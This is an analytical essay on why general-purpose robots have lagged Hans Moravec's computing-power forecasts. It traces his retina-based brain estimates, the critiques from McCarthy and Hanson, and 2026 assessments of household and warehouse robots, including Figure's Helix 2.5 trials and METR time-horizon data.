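# Why general-purpose robots lagged behind forecasts based on computing power

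## What did forecasters expect of robots, and why did they trust hardware trends?

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks in places that nobody has set up for it, such as clearing a kitchen table and then taking out the rubbish in a house it has never entered. Researchers have expected such machines since the 1950s. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. From the 1970s on, the roboticist Hans Moravec, first at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that a lack of computing power was holding robots back. He estimated how much they needed and used the falling price of chips to predict when they would have it. Computing power then grew roughly as he expected, but robots that can do varied physical work did not arrive when he said they would.

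The question of why robots lagged behind forecasts matters outside robotics because Moravec's argument depends on the hardware claim, the general claim that capable AI software appears soon after adequate hardware becomes cheap. If that is true, anyone can use trends in chip prices to predict when future machines will arrive. In robotics, someone made such predictions early enough for others to check them.

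### Sensing, policy, movement

A robot works in a loop. Sensors such as cameras, range finders and joint gauges produce numbers, and a program turns those numbers into commands for the motors. The motors move the robot or something it is holding, and the sensors then pick up the changed scene. Roboticists call the program the policy. In Moravec's early work a person wrote it by hand, but today it is usually a trained neural network. Manipulation means handling objects with arms, grippers or hands, as opposed to moving about.

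Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), an updated reprint of an article by Moravec, describes a simple case, a warehouse vehicle from Seegrid, a company he co-founded. The vehicle takes in about one view a second through four cameras. Before it steers, its program picks out a few thousand distinctive patches, estimates where each one lies in space, and compares them with a map stored when a person first led the vehicle along the route. Its processors do this at about 5,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), Moravec's usual measure of computer speed.

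A robot's running compute is the calculation it needs each second to keep this loop going. If the computer is too slow, the robot moves slowly. Around 1980, Moravec's camera-guided Stanford Cart, with a computer of about 1 MIPS, took five hours to cover 30 metres, as he recalled in *Robots*, a talk from about 2000. Training compute is the total calculation that developers do once, beforehand, to produce the policy. They measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), and it need not happen near the robot. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, already expected big factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, to work through the training examples. The manufacturer would then copy the result into every machine. However, his famous estimate covers only running compute.

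### From a retina to a brain

Moravec wanted to know how much computing a capable robot would need. He had no such robot to measure, so he looked for a part of the nervous system whose job a computer could already do. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its circuits detect edges and motion before signals reach the rest of the brain, and robot vision programs had to do much the same.

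In *Rise of the Robots*, the original version of the article, from December 1999, Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain. The retina makes about 10 edge or motion detections a second in each of about a million small regions of the image, or 10 million a second in total. An efficient vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 gram of processing circuitry, which gives 75 million MIPS for the brain. Moravec rounded this to 100 million. The 1998 paper had compared sizes instead of weights, with a ratio of 100,000, and reached 100 million directly.

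Moravec offered one cross-check of his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers use about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. He may be right, but he gave no independent reason for choosing a thirtieth rather than a third or a three-hundredth, so the check adds little support to his estimate.

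The step from retina to brain is the weak one, and critics challenged it immediately. Anders Sandberg, writing alongside Robin Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that the retina is a flat, highly optimised and rather uniform structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would put the estimate at 1 to 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but a lower estimate would make it too large.) When he counted signals between columns of cortical cells instead, he got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count, since evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. He granted that the retina might be more or less computationally dense than average brain tissue, and that he did not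 know which.

Reasonable methods therefore gave estimates that differed by a factor of up to ten thousand. Such differences affect a forecast date less than their size suggests. If computing power at a given price doubles every year, a hundredfold error in the estimate moves the date by less than seven years. If it doubles every two years, the same error moves the date by about thirteen. By Moravec's reckoning, the speed of calculation rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, and the amount of calculation a given sum would buy rose another millionfold by 1980. In the mid-1970s engineers announced the end of chip progress, but it sped up. When similar articles appeared in 1996, Moravec saw no reason to believe them. Forecasters could therefore date the hardware fairly safely, but they had no comparable trend for dating the software.

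### How the dates moved

Moravec kept track of his own revisions. The table follows the account in Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| When he made the estimate | Running compute for human-level performance | Machine he had in mind | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 million MIPS | a million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | in about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | no new figure | a supercomputer, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | in about 20 years |
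| Mid-1980s, for the book *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 million MIPS | a $10,000 computer | about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s, for the book *Robot* | 100 million MIPS | a $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

Moravec's forecast date for human-equivalent computers moved later mainly because he changed his view of who would pay for them. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, expected a million dollars to buy human equivalence within ten years. By the 1980s he had given up on a crash programme and was waiting for ordinary buyers. Twenty years after the first forecast, he wanted a hundred times the power for a thousandth of the price. Together those changes come to a factor of 100,000, or about seventeen doublings, which take 25 to 34 years at the rates he reported for the decades before 1990. The date also moved partly because he had guessed in 1978 that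 computing would get a thousand times cheaper in a decade, while his later figures imply something like a hundred times.

Moravec's nearer forecasts were for robots with lesser minds than a human's, which could still be useful. He imagined four generations of "universal robots", each matched to an animal. In the left-hand forecast below, the power figures and the first and last dates come from the 1999 article. The two middle dates follow from the preface to *Robot*, in which each generation spans a decade. He put that preface online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998). The right-hand forecast is his revision in *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003).

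| Generation | How it would work | Forecast of 1998–99 | Forecast of 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | runs fixed programs for simple chores | 5,000 MIPS, 2010 | 10,000 MIPS, 2020 |
| Mouse-like | adjusts its behaviour through reward and punishment | 100,000 MIPS, about 2020 | 300,000 MIPS, about 2033 |
| Monkey-like | rehearses tasks in a simulation of its surroundings | 5 million MIPS, about 2030 | 10 million MIPS, about 2043 |
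| Human-like | reasons and generalises | 100 million MIPS, 2040 | 300 million MIPS, about 2053 |

Moravec expected the first generation of robots to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Industrial robots already had arms good enough for manual work, so he did not think that bodies were the obstacle. His forecast that computing power would rise from 5,000 to 100 million MIPS in thirty years required it to double only about every two years. When he wrote, the computing power that a given sum would buy was doubling every year, so his forecast did not assume that the boom of the 1990s would last.

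In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) explained the differences between four generations of robots using the example of making beef Stroganoff. A first-generation robot that bangs its elbow on a cabinet while chopping will do so every time, until the owner moves it or the manufacturer fixes the program. A second-generation robot has alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the other hand, and each collision makes it less likely to repeat the choice that led to it. The third generation, which Moravec compared to a monkey, first cooks the dish many times in simulation, so that it makes its mistakes there. The fourth adds a reasoning program. The second and third generations learn by methods now common in robotics, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a score for success) and training in simulation. Moravec dated each according to the computing it would need.

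Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed for the first universal robot is hard to test because he kept raising it as hardware improved. He put it at 1,000 MIPS in 1991, 5,000 in 1999, 10,000 in 2003 and 20,000 in the 2008 reprint. An ordinary desktop computer of 2008, at a little over 10,000 MIPS, had ten times the power he required in 1991 but only about half of his 2008 figure. The brain weight he gave for the guppy, his yardstick for a robot that finds its own way around, also rose from 0.01 gram in 2003 to 0.1 gram in 2008. None of these changes is large compared with the uncertainty in the retina calculation.

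### The years at 1 MIPS

By 1990, computers had been improving for decades but robots had not, which seems to be evidence against the view that better computers lead to better robots. Moravec argued in 1998 that AI researchers had never got the better computers. He wrote that general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an individual AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS.

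AI researchers stayed at 1 MIPS from the mid-1960s until around 1990 because their budgets per machine fell as quickly as prices did. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec's summary of the relevant chapter of *Robot*, lists what they could afford: $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, when defence money was flowing after Sputnik; $1 million machines in the 1970s; $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s; and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Around 1990 an ordinary personal computer reached 1 MIPS, and there was no cheaper class of machine to move down to. The power available to researchers then doubled yearly, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

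Home computers then began to recognise printed text and speech, and robots found their own way along office corridors. In October 1995 an experimental vehicle, Navlab V, crossed the United States from Washington to San Diego, driving itself more than 95 percent of the time under the control of a 25-MIPS laptop. Moravec used chess as a comparison. Computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for the publicity, so chess avoided the freeze in computing power, and its programs improved steadily from the 1950s to Deep Blue while most of AI stagnated.

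Moravec used the record of computer vision to rank tasks by the computing power they require. At 1 MIPS a program can track a white line, at 10 it can follow a complex grey patch, at 100 it can follow a road, and at 1,000 it has a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. He put finding objects in clutter, which a robot must do before it can pick anything up, at 10,000 MIPS. He based that figure on programs that already did the job in about an hour at 10 MIPS; a machine a thousand times faster would need under four seconds. This is the most convincing part of his evidence, because the software already existed and needed only faster hardware. The figures are rough, though. In this paper he rated Navlab at 100 MIPS, four times the speed of the laptop he later described.

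Hanson objected that progress had tracked computer speed in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, the very fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought them limited by computing. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge of the world a program needed. A correlation found in the first group is weak evidence about the second. Moravec answered that those researchers had dealt only with the conscious surface of thought, and that the unconscious remainder needs both enormous computing and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson then asked whether gathering that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if computing grew very suddenly, and that bigger AI systems would soon require far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet managed. He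 still considered computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of 1998, and he expected a future robot industry to collect the data in the course of business.

### McCarthy's objection

Moravec recalled that John McCarthy, his adviser and the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, held nearly the opposite view. McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

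McCarthy was more careful in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), his notes on the first version of Moravec's essay. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence or vision, even with a billion times the processing power. He thought that the computers of the time, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he allowed that the shortest path might well include the millionfold increase that Moravec was asking for.

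McCarthy then used Moravec's own figures to dispute his claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and merely took too long. He called the claim "simply false" and proposed a test. By Moravec's figures, the laboratory's computer should be able to process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds (a little under two days), and a newer model in 32,000 seconds (about nine hours). If brute force solved vision, McCarthy argued, Moravec could already demonstrate it by letting a computer run that long on one picture.

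That is a good objection. A correct program with too little computing power runs slowly but still gives correct answers, so someone who has the right program should be able to show them. A robot among moving objects cannot spend nine hours interpreting a single view, but a program can spend that long on a photograph.

Moravec gave the best reply in his essays of the time. His program for steering a vehicle by television camera took several minutes to process each frame. Testing a change meant processing tens of frames, which took hours, and many of the ideas he most wanted to try would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, stretching each trial to days or weeks. On this account, he lacked the right program because his computer was too slow for him to find it. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, compared the situation to early aviation. He argued that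 flight with a weak engine is "heartbreakingly difficult", that a roof shingle will fly with enough power, and that engineers learned the finer points of aerodynamics after they had some bad aeroplanes in the air.

McCarthy and Moravec disagree less than they seem to, because Moravec could accept McCarthy's claim that ideas were missing and add that computing is how one gets them. They still differ on how long the ideas take to arrive once the computing is available, and neither offered a way to estimate it. Moravec (2000) later wrote in *Ripples and Puddles* that the view that hardware is sufficient and concepts are lacking can seem plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

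### Why hands would come late

The contrast between reasoning and sensing is the core of what people now call Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His 1991 essay notes that Carnegie Mellon had built desk-sized computers that played grandmaster chess if someone typed in the moves, but that a robot to move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable. He told IT World Canada that vacuuming a rug is much harder for a computer than proving theorems.

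Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it, though they had no better reasoners to compare themselves with. On this view, the skills that feel easy to people are the ones that use the most computation. Moravec estimated that in 1991 an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning, and a million times weaker at perception and movement.

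In 1998 Moravec illustrated the idea by comparing human abilities to a landscape and computing power to a slowly rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He wrote that the flood had begun to cover the lowlands around the middle of the twentieth century and had since reached the foothills. At that rate, he expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

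Moravec's flood metaphor implies that machines will prove theorems while robots still struggle with laundry, so robots lagging behind other AI is not evidence against him. His timetable is easier to challenge. He expected machines to match human hand-eye coordination around 2048, but he also promised a robot by 2010 that could dust and tidy with the brainpower of a lizard. Both forecasts can hold only if household chores need a small fraction of human dexterity. The retina calculation doesn't show that they do. It converts a weight of nerve tissue into MIPS, which gives an estimate of a lizard's computing power but not of how much computing power housework requires.

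### Three readings of the hardware claim

Moravec said in 1999 what would prove him wrong. If greater computer power did not eventually lead to human-level abilities, he wrote, roboticists would one day find particular animal or human skills that they could not give to a robot, even though its computer matched the whole brain. Researchers would then have to look for some fundamental ability that brains have and computers lack, but he saw no evidence of one.

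Taken literally, this test cannot begin until robots can use about 100 million MIPS, though Moravec's animal ladder implies earlier trials at 5,000 and 100,000 MIPS. He also didn't say how long robots should have to acquire a skill once the hardware arrives. A two-year delay would hardly refute the claim, but a thirty-year delay would surely count against it to some degree, even if the cause turned out to be quite ordinary and not a missing principle of mind. How much the robot record counts against the hardware claim therefore depends on how one interprets the claim, and Moravec's writings support three versions of it.

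The boldest reading of Moravec's claim, which we can call the prompt reading, is that software catches up with hardware within a few years in every field. This is the natural reading of his 1998 abstract, where he writes that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware. His dates for the robot generations also depend on something like it. It is the easiest reading to refute, because it fails if software in even one field still lags after many years of serious effort with adequate, cheap hardware.

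The discovery reading holds that cheap compute speeds up the search for software because researchers can try more things. The 1976 essay makes this argument, saying that more processing power lets people compare rival schemes by experiment. Moravec sent Hanson a toy model of the idea. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, when workstations become powerful enough. If all but ten are dismissed and the savings are spent on supercomputers for the rest, adequate hardware arrives in year 14. Moravec did not expect the ten to succeed, because ten people cannot make enough attempts, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model lacked its most important part, a rule for how the number of successful trials depends on people and machines. Without such a rule, the discovery reading implies that cheaper compute speeds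 progress but cannot be used to predict dates. It also implies that a field gains less from cheap chips if its trials use up resources other than computing.

On the narrowest version, the experience reading, more computing power leads to the needed software only where it can also supply the experience to learn from. Moravec never stated this view, but he came close when he conceded Hanson's point about data gathering, and his own success stories illustrate it. Deep Blue could generate 200 million chess positions a second for itself. Sphinx II, Carnegie Mellon's 1992 speech recogniser, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with some extra signal-processing circuitry, but its word detectors depended on hundreds of hours of speech recorded from thousands of volunteers, which no chip could have produced. If learning to fold a shirt is more like learning to recognise speech than learning to play chess,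 faster computers will help a robot only to the extent that something turns computing into practice, as Moravec hoped the simulated kitchen would.

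## How far have robots fallen short of those forecasts?

Moravec's first forecast date was 2010, when he expected lizard-like robots to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He wrote that they would handle only the situations their programs covered, and would often work inefficiently or not at all when circumstances changed. Nobody sold even such a limited robot in 2010, and the four chores have had quite different histories since.

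### The four chores of 2010

| Chore | What existed in 2010 | What exists in late 2026 | Moravec's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | robot vacuums, on sale for eight years | a mass-market product | met early |
| Delivering packages | carts in hospital corridors | street robots and drones in small zones of a few cities | missed, then partly met |
| Taking out the garbage | a street robot on trial in one Italian town | robots that carry a bag but do not take it out of the bin | missed |
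| Dusting | no product | company demonstrations of wiping surfaces | missed |

Moravec's best forecast was about vacuuming. In 1999 about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work worldwide, and their makers were struggling or defunct. The most common kind followed wires buried under factory floors. Moravec nonetheless predicted that the first mass market for robots would be for small vacuum cleaners that could fit under furniture and drive back to a dock to recharge. Three years later iRobot put the Roomba on sale for $200, a fifth of the price he had in mind. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) estimated the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion and expected it to double in five years.

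He was less accurate about how the vacuums would work and what would follow them. He thought they would learn their way around a home, but the early Roombas had no map and bounced from wall to wall. He also expected sales of vacuums to attract money for cleaning robots with arms for dusting, scrubbing and picking things up, and sales of those to fund larger machines with stronger and more dexterous arms. Companies sold robot vacuums for more than twenty years before Roborock put a small arm on a model in 2025 to lift socks and other light objects off the floor. A vacuum can bump into a chair leg without doing harm and doesn't have to pick up objects, so manufacturers learned little about handling them from two decades of sales.

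In 2010, robotic carts already carried medicines and linen around some hospitals, though staff loaded and unloaded them. By early 2026, according to Rivière and Denain, Uber Eats had been using wheeled robots in parts of Japan for nearly two years, Just Eat was using four-legged ones in Britain, and the drone companies Wing and Zipline were delivering in a few American cities. The wheeled robots travel at about 7 km/h and sometimes get stuck in the middle of the road. Moravec was right that robots would do paid delivery work, but they started more than ten years later than he forecast and still do it in very few places.

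Taking out the garbage shows most clearly that robots have more trouble handling objects than travelling. In 2010 the Tuscan town of Peccioli tried out a robot called DustCart, which drove to a resident's door on request, waited for the resident to put in a bag of rubbish, and drove it away. Sixteen years later, robots still struggle to handle the bag themselves. Loki Robotics has a one-armed robot that takes a trash bag out of a building, using the elevator, but it is about ten times slower than a person and cannot close the bag. Tesla's humanoid (human-shaped) robot Optimus has picked up a bag, opened the lid of an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in, but it did this in a training warehouse and without walking anywhere. When Rivière and Denain made their assessment, no robot had shown that it could pull a full bag out of an indoor bin or tie it shut.

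Dusting is the least documented of the four. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo* describes the closest example, a demonstration in which a humanoid robot made by the Californian company Figure wipes surfaces. Wiping a clear table is much easier than dusting a shelf, where the robot would have to lift each ornament and put it back.

### Fourteen tasks and five grades

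Moravec's four chores are a small sample that he picked himself. Rivière and Denain graded fourteen tasks: five industrial, six household and three in navigation. They chose tasks that matter economically, that require skills useful elsewhere, and that enough robots have attempted to allow a judgement. For each task, they took the best-performing robot of any shape and assessed its success rate, its speed compared with a person's, its cost, and whether it shows transfer, which means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data. They left out robots that follow a script or a remote operator, which excludes most industrial robots now in use.

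The lowest grade, "early research stage," means that robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means they have most of the necessary abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled surroundings. "Pilot deployment" means real work within a limited area or scope, and "production deployment" means commercial use with proven economic value.

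| Task | Grade, February 2026 | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | production deployment | above 99% | close to human |
| Folding basic laundry | validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on jeans and the like | about 5 times slower on simple items, at least 10 times on jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | validated in lab | often fails at the first try | slow; companies speed up the videos as much as tenfold |
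| Cleaning a kitchen | significant limits in lab | no robot does the whole job | about 40% slower when loading a dishwasher |
| Taking out the trash | significant limits in lab | no robot does the whole job | about 10 times slower |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | early research stage | one robot holds planks while a person drives the screws | no figure |
| Cooking simple meals | early research stage | no general robot has made pasta or a salad | about 60% of human speed at the griddle |

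Amazon's Vulcan, the warehouse robot at the top of the table, is a fixed arm that picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets. It works in an area closed to people and signals for help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person, after an employee has moved it into position. Zippy, the cooking robot at the bottom of the table, handles meat well enough for a chef with two Michelin stars to use it, but people peel and cut the ingredients first.

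Rivière and Denain judged independently, but mostly from company material. Their figure of above 99 percent for warehouses comes from interviews with roboticists. The laundry percentages come from Physical Intelligence, the company that built the robot. Companies tend to publish their better takes, and one whose robot could tie up a trash bag would have filmed it, so the low grades in this table are more trustworthy than the high ones.

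The grades are much better for navigation than for handling objects. All three navigation tasks (carrying a person through a large building, delivering food and inspecting things under water) have reached at least pilot deployment, but only one of the eleven object-handling tasks, warehouse picking, has done so. Rivière and Denain explain that small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. It also doesn't have to manage contact forces while navigating. Driverless cars, which already carry passengers in several cities, benefit from the same tolerance for small errors.

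In handling tasks, a robot's success depends on how much people can arrange its surroundings. DYNA Robotics reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4 percent success and no human help, at about 60 percent of human speed. In a commercial laundry, its robots folded over 200,000 towels in three months. These results are impressive, but each involved one kind of flat cloth on one kind of table. A home has many kinds of cloth and no fixed table, and its owner will eventually buy new kinds of cloth.

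Rivière and Denain therefore regard transfer as the main bottleneck. Physical Intelligence has filmed a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door with a key, about five times slower than a person, but there's no evidence that it could open other locks. The company's strongest evidence of transfer comes from tidying and laundry. It trained a model called π0.5 on data from around 104 homes and then had it tidy other homes, and a later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Slowness matters less, because a robot that takes half an hour to do the laundry still saves its owner the work, and one that runs twenty hours a day makes up for much of its slowness.

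### Three chores in thirty homes

The most informative new result since February has come from Figure. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced on 17 September that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robot, running a model called Helix 2.5, to work in them "without any new training". Earlier versions had learned from data that Figure collected in the places where they would later work, so they could look very capable without showing that their skills carried over to new places. In a demonstration of one earlier version, Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids tidied a bedroom in under two minutes.

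Figure tested its new model, Helix 2.5, on three chores, with 140 attempts at each, according to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum. The robot had to tidy a living room by putting all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, and make a bed with two pillows and a duvet. It had one minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel. An attempt failed if the robot completed only part of the chore or if a person had to step in for safety.

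Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts at household tasks, or 56 percent. In 140 attempts at each task, it made the bed 94 times (67 percent), folded the towels 87 times (62 percent) and put away the toys 56 times (40 percent). In Figure's own video, it cleared a living room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (智东西, 2026).

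Figure calls this work "zero-shot" because the model had not been trained on these homes, toys, towels or bedding, and Figure checked the training data for overlaps. But the model had been trained on all three chores elsewhere, with a separate version for each. No robot had to work out for itself what looking after a house involved. The homes may not have been typical either. The Chinese technology magazine 极客公园, in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), remarked that they still looked a lot like thirty well-lit showrooms.

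The improvement came from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing physical tasks. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week, adding about 35 minutes of experience every second. Figure trained a second model with the same design and the same examples of the three chores but without Index, and that model succeeded in only 35 of the 420 attempts, or 8 percent. Figure also trained models on one, two, four and eight units of Index data and found that each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. Its forecast of the fourth result, based on the first three, was very close. However, these results measure prediction error, so they don't show how much more data would raise the share of chores finished from 56 percent to 95.

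Tony Zhao, co-founder of the competitor Sunday Robotics, pointed to the failures and replied that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, another competitor, who is developing humanoids, took the numbers as proof that imitation learning (training a policy to copy recorded examples) does not generalise at all. He expects a system to work every time in a new place. That seems too strict, because Helix 2.5 did seven times as well as the model without Index, which really did fail to generalise. 极客公园 suggested that expectations had risen partly because general-purpose models such as GPT-6 can now attempt robot tasks that nobody trained them for.

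Zhao's point is stronger, although his company's own numbers are not directly comparable. Sunday reports that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 percent. Sunday counted each garment as one attempt, while Figure required four towels in a row. If each towel succeeds or fails independently, Figure's 62 percent corresponds to about 89 percent per towel, and Sunday's rate would give about 96 percent for four garments in a row. The different scoring therefore explains much of the gap, and Figure's use of unfamiliar homes may explain some of the rest. By the same arithmetic, Helix 2.5 puts away a single toy about 94 percent of the time. Most of its individual actions work, but it fails at chores because a chore contains many actions and it does not notice or repair enough of its mistakes.

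In the 1990s, customers routinely sent back factory robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner or fell down the stairs. Moravec concluded that a commercial robot must run for six months without serious trouble. Helix 2.5 does not meet that standard, since it fails at nearly half its chores.

Laundry and tidying stay at Epoch AI's "validated in lab" grade, because Figure's new results come from its own test in rented houses, not from a deployment. The results do make that grade more secure, since they include failure counts from unfamiliar homes, while earlier evidence was mostly video. The trash and kitchen grades also stay the same because Figure tested neither chore.

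Households can already buy a humanoid robot. 1X sells one called NEO for $20,000, the price at which Rivière and Denain thought a robot could find a large consumer market if it handled laundry and cleaning with over 90 percent reliability. But NEO lacks the necessary autonomy, and a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset runs it, as Компьютерра reported in October in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). In July, Vargas (2026) had praised NEO's touch-sensitive hands in *Home robots can already walk* but concluded that it still needed reliable autonomy before it could take on everyday chores.

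### What outsiders measure

Every success rate cited so far comes from a company or from people who work with its robots, and outside tests look worse. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a finding from Stanford University's annual AI Index that robots fail at roughly 88 percent of household tasks. This is consistent with Figure's 56 percent success rate, because Figure chose three chores and trained a version of its model for each, and a company that picks its own chores will nearly always score higher than one tested on someone else's list.

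Independent tests are also rare. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* gives cost as the main reason. A language model can answer a thousand test questions overnight, but a robot needs hardware and someone to reset the scene after every attempt. One project, RoboArena, spreads the work among volunteers who compare pairs of policies on their own robots, but some teams that signed up often failed to complete their assigned evaluations. Until independent testing improves, people will depend largely on sellers for information about how good household robots are.

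### The pace of software

Robots could be far behind other AI and still be catching up, so the rate of improvement matters as well as the level. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks improvement using a system's "time horizon". This is the length of task the system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human professional. On software and research tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and perhaps every four months from 2024.

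METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) examines whether other fields followed the same pattern, using nine existing benchmarks and Tesla's driver-assistance system. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. The horizon for Tesla's system, measured by a different method suited to driving, took about 20 months to double. A horizon that doubles every four months would grow 32-fold in that time. Driving was the only physical task in the comparison and the slowest to improve.

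Slow progress in driving does not necessarily mean that household robots will also progress slowly. METR also studied programs that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. Their time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing about as fast, roughly two years behind. Robots that handle objects could resemble either case. METR did not measure any, and listed a robot benchmark only among possible future experiments. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR adds that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably differ by several orders of magnitude.

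The Figure results allow a rough estimate of Helix 2.5's time horizon. A person could put fourteen toys in a basket in about a minute and fold four towels in one or two. Helix 2.5 succeeds at the first task 40 percent of the time and the second 62 percent, so its horizon is somewhere around a minute for practised chores in an unfamiliar home. By early 2025, the best models had reached about 100 minutes on software tasks. This comparison is crude, and METR warns that the measure fails where longer tasks are not harder. DYNA's robot, for example, folded napkins for 24 hours. Tasks are often hard for robots because they are unfamiliar, which a time horizon does not capture.

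According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, fail in roughly one in three attempts, while robots fail at nearly nine in ten household tasks. Moravec's paradox predicts a gap in that direction.

### Sixteen years and counting

Moravec predicted the first universal robot for 2010, and sixteen years later it still has not arrived. In 2003 he moved the date to 2020, which robots have now missed by six years. His second generation, first due around 2020, is harder to judge because abilities have not developed in the order he predicted. Today's robots already learn from trial and error and from recorded examples, which he expected only in the second and third generations, but they still cannot reliably do the simple chores he expected of the first.

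The timing also varies by chore. Robot vacuums arrived eight years before the 2010 date and delivery robots a decade or more after it, while nobody yet knows how late robots for dusting and garbage will be. Moravec's forecast for human-like robots is 2040, more than thirteen years from now, so only the intermediate milestones count against him so far.

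## Did robots have the computing power the forecasts called for?

The late arrival of robots is evidence against the hardware claim only if robots had adequate hardware. Fast computers can exist for years before roboticists can afford them, and roboticists who can afford them may not be able to use all of their speed. The computing power for running robots reached Moravec's thresholds on time or early, but even the leading robot models have been trained with a small fraction of the computing power used to train language models.

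### When the hardware arrived

High-end desktop computers reached 1,000 MIPS in 1999, and ordinary desktops were a little above 10,000 by 2008. If growth was steady in between, desktops passed Moravec's requirement of 5,000 MIPS for the lizard-like robot around 2005. If speeds doubled every one to two years after 2008, desktops passed the mouse-like robot's 100,000 MIPS between 2011 and 2015.

| Robot generation | Speed required in the 1999 forecast | When affordable hardware reached it | Forecast date of the robot |
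|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | 5,000 MIPS | about 2005, on a desktop computer | 2010 |
| Mouse-like | 100,000 MIPS | between 2011 and 2015, on a desktop computer | about 2020 |
| Monkey-like | 5 million MIPS | mid-2010s, on a graphics card | about 2030 |
| Human-like | 100 million MIPS | by 2020, on a $10,000 chip | 2040 |

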